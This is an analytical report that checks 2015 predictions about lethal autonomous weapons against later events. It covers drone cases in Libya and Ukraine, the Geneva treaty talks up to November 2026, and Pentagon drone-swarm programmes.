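They thought weapons that met a stricter definition were nowhere near feasible. Recognition software compared radar signals and images with a stored library. It could find large objects such as tanks and air bases, but it couldn't tell whether civilians were beside them. If people can't tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, a machine can't learn the difference from them either. They expected such problems to delay the feared weapons, "perhaps indefinitely", and expected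 technological developments to contradict parts of the letter "very soon".

Part of the reply is in the letter's definition, which doesn't cover a laser-guided missile because a person points the laser. Ganascia and colleagues themselves explained that for centuries a soldier aimed at the target, whereas with an autonomous weapon someone describes the target in advance and the machine attacks whatever matches. A practical test for the cases below is therefore whether a person pointed at the target or only described it.

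The signatories also didn't claim that these weapons would be able to obey the law, and a drone that can't recognise a civilian is still an autonomous weapon, though probably a worse one. But the critics were right that "people meeting certain pre-defined criteria" could mean almost anything. They noted that "target is moving" is a criterion that needs no AI, while finding someone who resembles a sketch and is trying to hide is very hard.

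The critics also misquoted the letter when they denied that the weapons were "feasible within a few years". The signatories had written "within years, not decades", which allows much longer. The critics have a better case against the misquoted version.

### Harpy and Harop

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy, which dates from before 2000, detects enemy radar signals. Its crew chooses the area and the kinds of radar to look for, and the drone dives at a matching transmitter without anyone selecting that particular radar or approving the dive.

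The Harpy is an autonomous weapon by the US definition. The evidence is good in this case, because autonomy is the weapon's advertised purpose and it needs no radio link to do its job. It doesn't need modern AI to recognize its targets, because few other things transmit like a military radar.

Its successor, the Harop, also carries a camera. An operator normally watches the picture, picks the target and can call off the attack. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020, but those strikes aren't evidence that a machine chose a target. The Harop can also home in on radars by itself, so the wreckage wouldn't show whether the weapon or an operator made the choice.

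If the Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon, the letter's claim was already true years before anyone signed it, so it deserves no credit as a forecast. The new development, according to the signatories, was a weapon that uses AI to recognise ordinary objects or people. The scores below use this narrower definition unless stated otherwise.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is close to the letter's example. It is a quadcopter with a camera and a small warhead, made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described its use a year earlier, when troops loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar were retreating from forces allied to the government in Tripoli. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the troops and "remotely engaged" them. It added that the systems were programmed to attack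 without a data connection to an operator.

Many news reports treated this as the first time a robot had decided to kill a person. But the panel described what the weapon could do without showing which mode anyone had used, and it didn't attribute a particular death to a Kargu-2. The phrase "remotely engaged" even suggests an operator. An attack without a data connection could mean that the drone searched for a victim by itself, or that a person picked the target and the drone finished the attack alone.

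STM had advertised both manual and autonomous operation. After the headlines, its chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the panel had published nothing to refute him. No outsider knows whether an operator or the drone chose the targets, so the case can't count for or against the prediction.

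### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine have a pilot who steers by live video. Jamming can cut the link between them before the drone reaches its target. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a drone team for six months, found ordinary drones "highly susceptible" to jamming, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

Terminal guidance is the usual remedy for radio jamming. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, then software tracks it from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it. The drone no longer needs its radio link at that stage, so jamming the link has no effect. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes Ukrainian drones flying the last few hundred metres this way.

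The few published hit rates are hard to compare. In a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. But Jajcay wrote that 43% of his team's sorties with ordinary drones had hit the intended target. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain because units fly in different conditions and count failures differently.

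The technology spread fast. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the widespread use of guidance modules in Russian drones earlier. The two accounts may differ over what counts as AI or as "at scale". By January 2026, more and more front-line drones were finishing their attacks without human input, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026). By July, AI-guided Ukrainian drones were regularly hitting Russian supply lines, according to Trench Art.

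This is a large change in how the war is fought, but it doesn't confirm the letter's claim, because in the standard version the pilot still chooses the target.

Newer software makes this less clear. In *«Знайшов – уразив»* (2026), one user told Martyshchenko that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when the pilot may not see it at all. If the pilot then approves the attack, a person still makes the decision, but about a target that only the software has detected.

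### Drones that choose for themselves

In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked bombers parked at air bases. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports that, according to Ukraine, the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal. People had already picked the bases and aircraft to attack, so the drones had at most a limited choice of targets. The raid does show that a single operation can include both piloted and unpiloted strikes.

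The Russian V2U is a clearer case. That same month, Ukraine's military intelligence published an analysis saying the drone could search for and select targets by itself. In October Ukrainian forces intercepted one on the Pokrovsk front, according to Frontliner. The evidence comes from an enemy's examination of the hardware, which is a reasonable way to learn what a weapon can do but doesn't show whether a person or the drone chose the target on any particular flight.

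The closest match to the letter's quadcopter is a test that Ukraine reportedly carried out near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made it public on 10 June, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to dev.ua, he said that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which the AI looked for targets itself. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the drones cut their communications link.

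According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування* (2026), the team then sent piloted drones to look at the area, found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and concluded that the quadcopters had killed them. This is an inference from bodies found at a busy front, where soldiers die in many other ways.

Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* notes that Kokhanovskyy sells drones and told the story at a press event the Ukrainian embassy organised. Kyiv hasn't confirmed it, but the story is awkward for Ukraine, which officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It may well be true, though it depends on one witness who has a stake in it.

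Even if it is true, the drones did only the easy part of what the letter described. They were to attack whatever they found in a given area. Apart from location, that is hardly a criterion for choosing targets, and it is much closer to the critics' "target is moving" than to identifying a particular kind of person.

The best-documented attack came two years later, on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station. Once close, it selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise.

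Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the investigators' reasons for thinking so. The drones that hit the city carried cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. The wrecks contained the Jetson Orin, a minicomputer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the experts could open the terrain images it used to navigate and read the code that listed the kinds of target to attack.

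This evidence is far better than the evidence for Libya or Chasiv Yar, though Ukrainians handled all of it. Reporters saw and photographed the remains of two other drones, but nobody has published pictures of the one that did the killing. Nvidia confirmed what the module was.

The drone is better seen as having chosen its own target, though within a very small area, because the operators had described a tank without picking a particular one. They did choose the station, but someone always decides where to send an autonomous weapon, including the Harpy. If the station itself counts as the target, then the software only refined the aim, and this was an elaborate kind of terminal guidance.

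Ukraine has also gone further than its official position suggests. According to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the armed forces were testing AI in Crimea that selects targets on its own. Nobody had reported deaths from attacks in these tests by late August 2026.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify from outside

Autonomy is often a setting, which makes autonomous weapons harder to count than tanks or missiles, which an inspector can recognise by sight. Suppose a drone's software can recognise lorries. In one mode it draws a box around a lorry and waits for the pilot to approve an attack. In another it attacks as soon as its confidence score is high enough. The hardware and the explosion are the same in both modes, so a video filmed from the ground wouldn't show which one was used. A commander can switch modes between flights, or the drone can switch when it loses its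 signal.

Investigators therefore have to look for indirect signs, such as whether a drone can receive commands. If it can't, nobody approved its final choice of target, but if it can, a person may or may not have used the link. According to Frontliner, on 19 June 2025 Ukraine confirmed the first Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system. Investigators can't tell from its parts alone whether a person or the AI picked the target, so they will tend to miss autonomous attacks by drones that have radios.

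A missing antenna isn't conclusive evidence of autonomy either. Pilots steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds during flight, and other drones fly to set coordinates. The code in Zaporizhzhia helped to rule out these explanations. If the Russians encrypt the next version, that kind of evidence won't be available.

The side that launched the drone may have little proof itself. A weapon without a data link leaves few operator logs or video feeds, according to Small Wars Journal. That is presumably why Kokhanovskyy's colleagues had to send other drones to look for bodies. An army could honestly be unsure what its own weapon had attacked, and could more easily deny responsibility.

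Statements from the people involved don't fill the gap. Manufacturers want to sound advanced to buyers and responsible to everyone else, and governments publicise the enemy's autonomous weapons more readily than their own. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions, according to InternetUA. That may be true of his unit, but no outsider can check it. Both armies also say that when software recommends targets, a commander makes the decision. Marina Miron of King's College London said it was "impossible to find out" how far this is true, according to *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post.

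### The marks

The letter predicted only that autonomous weapons would become feasible, and they did within ten years. The V2U was at the front by June 2025, and it used the same family of Nvidia minicomputers that investigators later found in Zaporizhzhia. Russell's argument that engineers only had to combine existing parts holds up well. The letter's prediction would have been hard to disprove, though. One working weapon was enough to confirm it, but if none had appeared, the signatories could still have said that armies were able to build one and chose not to.

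Autonomous weapons had also been demonstrated and fielded by July 2025 if Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U correctly, though a small number of drones has to be enough to count as fielding. Whether the combat prediction came true depends on the deadline. The only evidence of combat use before July 2025 is the unresolved Libyan case, Kokhanovskyy's story and the V2U, whose individual attacks nobody can reconstruct. The Zaporizhzhia attack missed the strict deadline by less than a year and came nine years before the generous one.

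Autonomous weapons are not yet in wide use. McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September, in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, that they did not yet dominate any battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy was still warning in October that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

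Three other readings change the marks. If weapons that hunt radars count, the claims about feasibility, demonstration and fielding were all true before 2015. If the target in Zaporizhzhia was the petrol station, the combat claim goes back to "not yet due" for 2035. If the claim must cover the letter's example of quadcopters that hunt people, demonstration and combat use by 2025 both depend on Kokhanovskyy and can't be judged.

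Selva's decade was a good estimate. Human Rights Watch's 20 to 30 years was too long, since the V2U appeared after about 13 years. The critics' claim that the weapons would not be feasible "within a few years" can't be judged, because the lack of a confirmed weapon by 2020 doesn't prove that nobody could have built one. Nothing in Ukraine has resolved their deeper doubt about whether a machine can understand who is standing near its target.

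| Claim | Source and date | Deadline | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armies could deploy autonomous weapons | Future of Life Institute letter, July 2015 | July 2025 | The V2U was at the front by June 2025 | Came true |
| Same claim, raised to demonstration and fielding | Same | July 2025 | The V2U again, in small numbers | Came true |
| Same claim, raised to combat use | Same | July 2025 | Libya and Chasiv Yar remain unconfirmed | Cannot be judged |
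| Same claim, raised to combat use | Same | July 2035 | A drone chose its exact target in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 | Came true |
| Same claim, raised to wide use | Same | July 2025 | Neither side used AI drones at scale by June 2025 | Did not come true |
| Same claim, raised to wide use | Same | July 2035 | Terminal guidance is common, but full autonomy is still rare | Not yet due |
| The technology is about a decade away | Selva, 2016 | About 2026 | It existed by 2025 | Came true |
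| Full autonomy could come in 20 to 30 years | Human Rights Watch, November 2012 | 2032–2042 | It came at least seven years early | Came true |
| The weapons are not feasible "within a few years" | Ganascia and colleagues, 2018, on the 2015 letter | About 2020 | No confirmed case by then, which doesn't prove they were infeasible | Cannot be judged |

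## The predicted arms race, the spread of the weapons and the ban

The signatories of the July 2015 letter wanted a ban on autonomous weapons because they expected the weapons to spread. If any major military power pushed ahead, they wrote, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". They expected the weapons to become cheap and common and eventually reach the black market. *No sci-fi joke* (2015), an AFP report from the day of the announcement, highlighted the most frightening prediction, that terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing would get hold of them. Within days, other writers predicted that governments would ban the weapons, perhaps before any of this could happen.

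One working machine can show that a weapon is feasible. Predictions about consequences are harder to score, because they depend on what governments do, and the most important one is conditional.

### Marking a prediction with an "if" in it

Suppose someone says on Monday, "If it rains on Saturday, they'll cancel the match." If Saturday is dry, the prediction gets no score. If it rains and the teams play, the forecaster was wrong. If it rains and the organisers cancel, the prediction was true, but the forecaster's reasoning deserves no credit if they would have cancelled anyway, perhaps because half the team had flu.

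A marker therefore has to ask whether the condition held, whether the result followed, and whether the result would have come anyway. Nobody can observe the last of these, so the best available substitute is to look for other causes and check whether the same result appeared where the condition did not hold.

Warnings can be harder to score than other predictions because they are meant to prevent what they predict. If governments had banned autonomous weapons in 2016 and no arms race had followed, the letter might have been wrongly scored as a false alarm. There is no ban, so that problem doesn't arise here, but nobody can test the signatories' other belief, that a ban would have prevented the race.

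### Did an arms race follow?

The letter's condition was that a major military power push ahead with development, and Russia met it. By June 2025 Russia had the V2U, a drone that could search for and select targets by itself, at the front in Ukraine, so the development must have happened earlier.

Whether the result followed depends on what counts as a global arms race. A reasonable definition is that rivals in several parts of the world build up their weapons faster because of one another. The usual evidence is spending, production and the number of states that have the weapon, and autonomy makes all three harder to use. Before 1914 the British and German navies could count each other's battleships. A drone budget covers both piloted drones and those that can choose a target, and the two may differ only in their software and a cheap onboard computer. Drone spending and production can therefore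 double without adding any autonomous weapons, and autonomy can spread through an army without either figure showing it.

Counting states works a little better. If one accepts rather mixed evidence, at least four states (Israel, Turkey, Russia and Ukraine) have built or tested a weapon that fits the definition. In 2015 only Israel's radar-hunting Harpy was on the market. The increase shows that the technology spread, but it doesn't establish that there was an arms race, because states can acquire a weapon without competing with each other.

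The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of a race. In early June 2025, neither army was using AI drones at scale. Just over a year later, AI guidance was common and a Russian drone had chosen its own exact target. The change was fast, and each side could see what the other was doing. But most of these drones have only terminal guidance, and the two countries were already at war.

The race probably didn't have the cause the signatories gave. Both armies adopted AI guidance largely because jamming cut the link between pilots and their drones. They would have needed a way around jamming even if the enemy had no autonomous weapons. Scharre's speech to diplomats in April 2015 was better on this point, since he listed the need to fight through jamming separately from the fear that rivals would get the weapons first.

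A major power may not have been necessary either. Israel had the Harpy before 2000, and Turkey had the Kargu-2 by 2020. If the Ukrainian manufacturer Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 test near Chasiv Yar is true, Ukraine tried drones that choose their own targets about a year before it described the V2U. This weakens the letter's argument but makes its warning more serious, because persuading the major powers to hold back might not have been enough.

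The arms race prediction is best scored as "partly came true". Two states at war clearly competed, but the evidence that others are buying autonomous weapons in response to one another is much weaker. Counting all military AI could justify a higher score. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an August campaign brief by the Stop Killer Robots coalition, points to reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza. But those reports concern military AI in general, while the letter was about autonomous weapons.

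The prediction gets no extra credit for the words "virtually inevitable", which suggest a probability of 95% or more, because we can't tell from a single race whether the probability was that high or only 60%. *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a campaigner's essay in Scientific American from August 2015, said more cautiously that the weapons "could very quickly and easily" lead to races between rivals.

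### "The Kalashnikovs of tomorrow"

The signatories compared autonomous weapons to the Kalashnikov, a rifle so cheap and simple that armies and rebels own tens of millions of them. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would not need materials that are expensive and hard to get, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. Popular Science concluded that if anyone can field a swarm of disposable flying bombs, it is hard to see what would stop everyone from doing so.

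They were right about the cost. The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia in 2026 carried an ordinary commercial computer, and nothing in them was as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. So far, they have not been right about the number of weapons. Activists believe that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but have not been widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. These activists want a treaty urgently, so they have little reason to understate the numbers.

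The letter gave no date for any of this. The claim failed under the strict deadline of July 2025, but it is too early to score under the generous deadline of July 2035.

Small attack drones with human pilots already resemble the Kalashnikov much more closely than autonomous weapons do. They are cheap, armies use them in enormous numbers, and rebels can get them. Pilots turned out to be cheap and plentiful enough to make flying weapons common, which the signatories had expected software to do. Their definition of autonomous weapons excluded drones for which people make all the targeting decisions, so the spread of piloted drones can't count in their favour.

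### Armed groups, black markets and ethnic killing

Armed groups' use of drones is easy to document. In 2016 and 2017 Islamic State fighters around Mosul dropped grenades from quadcopters that hobbyists could buy in shops. Drones are used on a far larger scale in Sudan's war, where both the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that the United States has accused of genocide in Darfur, fly attack drones. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a United Nations figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. That figure covers both sides' drones, so it doesn't show how many people the paramilitaries killed.

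Sudan has many of the horrors the signatories described, including a warlord's army and ethnic massacres, but not the autonomous weapons. NPR calls the drones in Sudan, Ukraine and Gaza semi-autonomous and describes humans as still in control, "albeit very remotely". Events in Sudan therefore don't make the prediction correct, because it was about autonomous weapons.

The attacks attributed to autonomous weapons, both the better-documented ones and the disputed ones in Libya and Ukraine, all involve a state or forces allied to one. This is weak evidence that armed groups don't have such weapons. Investigators identified the autonomous drone in Zaporizhzhia by closely studying its wreckage and code, and a militia's drone that came down in Darfur would be unlikely to get the same scrutiny. A seized shipment, the prosecution of a dealer or a similar study of a captured drone would settle the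 question.

Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR in November 2026 that autonomous weapons are easy for individuals, non-state groups and criminals to buy or even make. If she is right, the black-market prediction has nearly come true. But she named no group that had done so, and she described the spread itself as something "we're likely to see" in the future. Her statement can reasonably be read as the institute repeating its own 2015 forecast.

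The signatories presented these events almost as a sequence: a race, then mass production, then a black market, then terrorists. Long sequences are less likely than they sound. If each of the four steps had a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be about 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But this calculation assumes that every step is necessary, and an armed group could skip the middle ones by adding software to drones it already flies.

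The signatories also called autonomous weapons ideal for assassination and ethnic killing. This claim fits the mark "cannot be judged", because it describes what the weapons would suit and doesn't predict that anyone would use them that way. It is also questionable. An assassin's drone has to find one particular person, who may be hiding, and Ganascia and colleagues had singled out that kind of search as very hard for a machine. To kill by ethnicity, the software would have to guess a person's ethnicity from their appearance. Where only one group lives in a place, an attacker doesn't need the software and can use ordinary bombs.

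### Forecasts that governments would ban the weapons

A Popular Science writer made the boldest forecast of a ban, calling autonomous weapons "a doomed technology". He argued that human rights groups and many AI researchers already wanted a ban, and that this consensus would grow as the weapons became more feasible or reached the battlefield. He also thought a ban would do no harm, because it would not affect other robots and would give governments political options against violators. He cited as precedents chemical and nuclear weapons, which governments had at least partly banned, though only after thousands of people had fallen victim to them.

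The Scientific American essay was more guarded. Its author, who belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote that "we can prevent" the weapons' development but that the window of opportunity was "rapidly closing". Neither a ban nor the lack of one could contradict this, because the window could have closed before a ban was agreed.

Governments had a good precedent for acting early. They had banned blinding laser weapons before anyone used them on a battlefield, as AFP noted, through the same treaty under which they were now discussing autonomous weapons. That treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can stop an agreement.

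Scoring the Popular Science forecast requires a threshold as well as a deadline. The lowest sensible threshold is a treaty in force that prohibits at least some autonomous weapons, even if the major powers haven't joined it. No such treaty was in force by August 2025, and none is now.

### The talks from 2013 to September 2026

The members first took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They later set up a formal expert group, and in 2023 they told it to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what sort of instrument. The Dutch ambassador called this "a carefully crafted formula" in Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. It allowed the group to write parts of a possible agreement without committing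 the members to make one.

The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft. The diplomats had to decide whether to aim for a strong text or one that everybody could accept. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned in 2025 that a poor definition adopted for the sake of consensus could damage the discussions "for decades or even centuries". The United States answered that the group needed, and could achieve, both quality and consensus.

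Support for a treaty grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of some kind of binding rules. That total is larger because it includes countries outside the convention and doesn't require support for this draft.

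The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations committee. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Dutch government welcomed a significant breakthrough. Magnus Løvold, who covers these talks in a newsletter, called the report "heavily watered-down".

### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the members had to decide what to do next when they met for their review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. According to Jurist, a legal news site, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. The majority held that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that make targeting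 decisions.

Campaigners put the number of supporters at 98, about three quarters of the membership. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all of them as supporters, but Jurist describes the same 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, and it blocked the agenda on the first day. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines. Israel had also indicated that it was reluctant to accept binding rules.

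*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how diplomats weakened the text over successive drafts. The organisation that publishes Løvold's newsletter campaigns for a treaty, so his wording may be slanted, but his account of the drafts is specific and consistent with the other reports.

| When | What states would do | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
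| Mandate of 2023 | "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument | Writing parts of a possible text |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | Treaty negotiations |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law | Treaty negotiations with few new rules |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Negotiations, with legal force left open |
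| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Drafting, with legal force and content left open |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and the majority dropped both. Delegates told one another privately that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

The adopted phrase commits states only to "elaborate" an instrument, which means working on a text. They have not promised to finish one, to prohibit anything or to be bound by the outcome. Because the decision must be "by consensus", any member, including Russia and the United States, can refuse the result. The "instrument" may be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines, and the expert group will recommend one or the other after it meets in 2027 and 2028.

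### Progress or failure?

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, called the outcome "a significant step forward", while a Swissinfo news report the same day called it a minimal consensus (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

The new mandate can be seen as progress from the 2023 one, because states have moved from working on elements of an instrument to working on the instrument itself, and they have set an end date. The consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible, so the realistic alternative may have been no mandate at all. The countries most likely to use the weapons also remain in the talks, and a treaty they ignored would mainly restrain countries that had no plans to build any. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, though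 she admitted that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty.

Critics compare the outcome with what the majority wanted. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had sought binding rules in 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wanted them drafted within a year. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to go on talking "for the 14th year". The critics' best argument is that Russia and the United States, which opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations in 2026, can veto a binding protocol in 2028 just as easily. In the meantime, they can point to the talks as a reason not to start others.

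The critics have the stronger case if the aim is binding rules for Russia and the United States, because nothing in the new mandate gives either country a reason to change its mind. But the majority could still open negotiations despite what happened that night in Geneva. According to Stop Killer Robots, Article 8 of the convention lets any state propose a protocol in writing, and a negotiating conference follows if at least 65 members agree. By August 2026, 66 members had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the draft, one more than needed, though some of them might hesitate to vote against Russia and the United States.

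States can also negotiate a ban outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still make the Popular Science forecast come true by 2035. The writer was right that support would grow as the weapons came closer, but he was wrong to treat a growing majority as enough, because the states with the most interest in the weapons each had a veto.

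### The marks

| Claim | Source and date | Deadline | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a major power pushes ahead, a global arms race follows | Future of Life Institute letter, July 2015 | July 2025 | Russia pushed ahead; Russia and Ukraine competed, but evidence of a global race in autonomous weapons is thin | Partly came true |
| Autonomous weapons become cheap and common | Same | July 2025 | The parts were cheap, but the weapons were rare | Did not come true |
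| Same claim | Same | July 2035 | No widespread rollout by late 2026 | Not yet due |
| They reach black markets, terrorists and warlords | Same | July 2035 | Armed groups fly piloted drones; the known autonomous cases involve states and their allies | Not yet due |
| They are ideal for assassination and ethnic killing | Same | None | This is a judgement of what the weapons suit, with no event to check | Cannot be judged |
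| An international ban is inevitable | Popular Science, August 2015 | August 2025 | No treaty | Did not come true |
| Same claim | Same | August 2035 | States agreed in November 2026 to "elaborate" an instrument | Not yet due |
| A ban is possible, but the window is closing | Scientific American, August 2015 | None | No outcome could contradict it | Cannot be judged |

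## Drone swarms and robot fleets in defence plans

Defence officials gave years, quantities and budgets more often than anyone else who made predictions in this period. Most of these statements were plans, which are harder to score as forecasts than such details make them look. An official can act to make a plan come true, and also gains by promising a lot, since the promise usually comes before the money.

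A mark for a plan means something different from a mark for a forecast, because meeting a plan takes competence more than foresight. A navy that promises 30 drones by December and has them by then has shown that it can run a programme. If the drones never appear, the engineers may have failed, or somebody may have sensibly cancelled a bad idea. The marks below record only whether the promised number existed by the promised date, whatever the reason.

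Officials can also choose which number to report. A government might order 1,000 drones, receive 400, issue 300 to its troops and use 50 in combat, and a spokesman could truthfully present any of these figures as progress.

Earlier programmes provide a rough baseline. The Defense Science Board's *Next-Generation Unmanned Undersea Systems* (2016) reviewed the US Navy's underwater drones and found that very few of the many projects had given the fleet anything useful. Three cancelled programmes had much the same history. The Navy had pursued one big project at a time, so people kept adding requirements to it until the price rose, the schedule slipped and the Navy gave up. A forecaster who predicted that each newly announced underwater drone would fail would probably have been right most of the time.

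### How drones coordinate without a leader

In a swarm, each drone adjusts its behaviour in response to the others. Engineers have two broad ways to achieve this without putting one drone in charge.

One way to coordinate a swarm relies on constant radio messages. Suppose four drones have to watch the four corners of a field. Each broadcasts its position and remaining battery, so all four hold the same list. Each runs the same calculation on that list and gets the same assignment of drones to corners. If one crashes, its broadcasts stop, and the other three recalculate.

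Perdix, the small drone that the Pentagon tested over California in October 2016, seems to work in roughly this way. According to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, every drone communicates with every other. Like a sports coach, an operator calls a "play", such as watching a field, and the drones determine how to carry it out. They can't change the play, which keeps the group's behaviour fairly predictable.

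The disadvantage is the amount of radio traffic. A group of 103 drones contains 5,253 possible pairs, and a group of 1,000 contains 499,500. Broadcasting and relaying messages reduces the load, but the method still depends on radio. If jamming leaves two drones with different lists, both may fly to the same corner.

The other way uses few messages or none. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) used insects as its model. Fire ants survive floods by linking their bodies into a raft, and each ant follows only a few simple rules. One of the board's military examples was a minefield that repairs itself. Each mine moves if another mine is close by and otherwise stays where it is. If a navy clears a lane through the field and the enemy drops more mines at the edge, the new mines are crowded together, so they keep moving, without a map or orders, until some of them reach the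 empty lane.

In another of the board's examples, quadcopters wait on the ground across an area and listen for enemy radios. When one detects a transmission, it flies towards the source and explodes. If the signal stops before it arrives, it treats the target as destroyed and lands again, so the drones don't need to send each other messages when a target is hit. An enemy could exploit this by switching the radio off for a few minutes, but couldn't use it during that time.

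Simple rules can produce behaviour that nobody intended. The board warned that it would be difficult to predict whether a swarm's reactions to a new situation would help or harm the mission. It also observed that most Pentagon projects were attempting the harder kind of swarm, with different types of vehicle, complex reasoning and heavy communication. Perdix was in between, because its drones were identical but exchanged messages constantly.

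### What became of Perdix and its relatives

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory adapted Perdix, a drone designed by students, for military use in 2013. A fighter jet first dropped the drones from its flare dispensers in September 2014. A year later 20 of them flew as a swarm in Alaska, and the test with 103 followed in October 2016. Each drone weighed 290 grams and could fly for a little over 20 minutes.

The Pentagon announced the test in January 2017 and gave two versions of its next step. According to the fact sheet, the Strategic Capabilities Office was looking for companies that could rapidly build 1,000 drones "this year", which Defense News took to mean by the end of 2017. The Department of Defense press release gave no date and set a goal of producing them "in batches of up to 1,000", which even a batch of 50 would meet.

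It is unclear whether anyone built the 1,000 Perdix drones, or whether the armed services adopted them as the office intended. The Pentagon was still trying to get cheap drones in bulk in 2023, which suggests that Perdix had not met the need.

The US Navy's LOCUST programme had a more precise goal. The Office of Naval Research's *LOCUST* (2015) announced that a ship would launch 30 autonomous, swarming drones in rapid succession in 2016. Defense Update reported that by April 2015 the programme had flown nine drones that kept formation by themselves. There is no clear public account of whether the Navy carried out the 30-drone launch on time, so the claim can't be judged.

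DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran three related programmes. Gremlins was meant to launch drones from a large aircraft and catch them in mid-air. CODE developed software for drones to divide up a mission while jamming limits their radio links. OFFSET worked on tactics for up to 250 small robots in a city. All three led to demonstrations, and a Gremlins aircraft caught a drone in flight in October 2021. The programmes may have done all that DARPA asked of them, but they haven't yet given troops a swarm.

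### "The Coming Swarm" and swarms in combat

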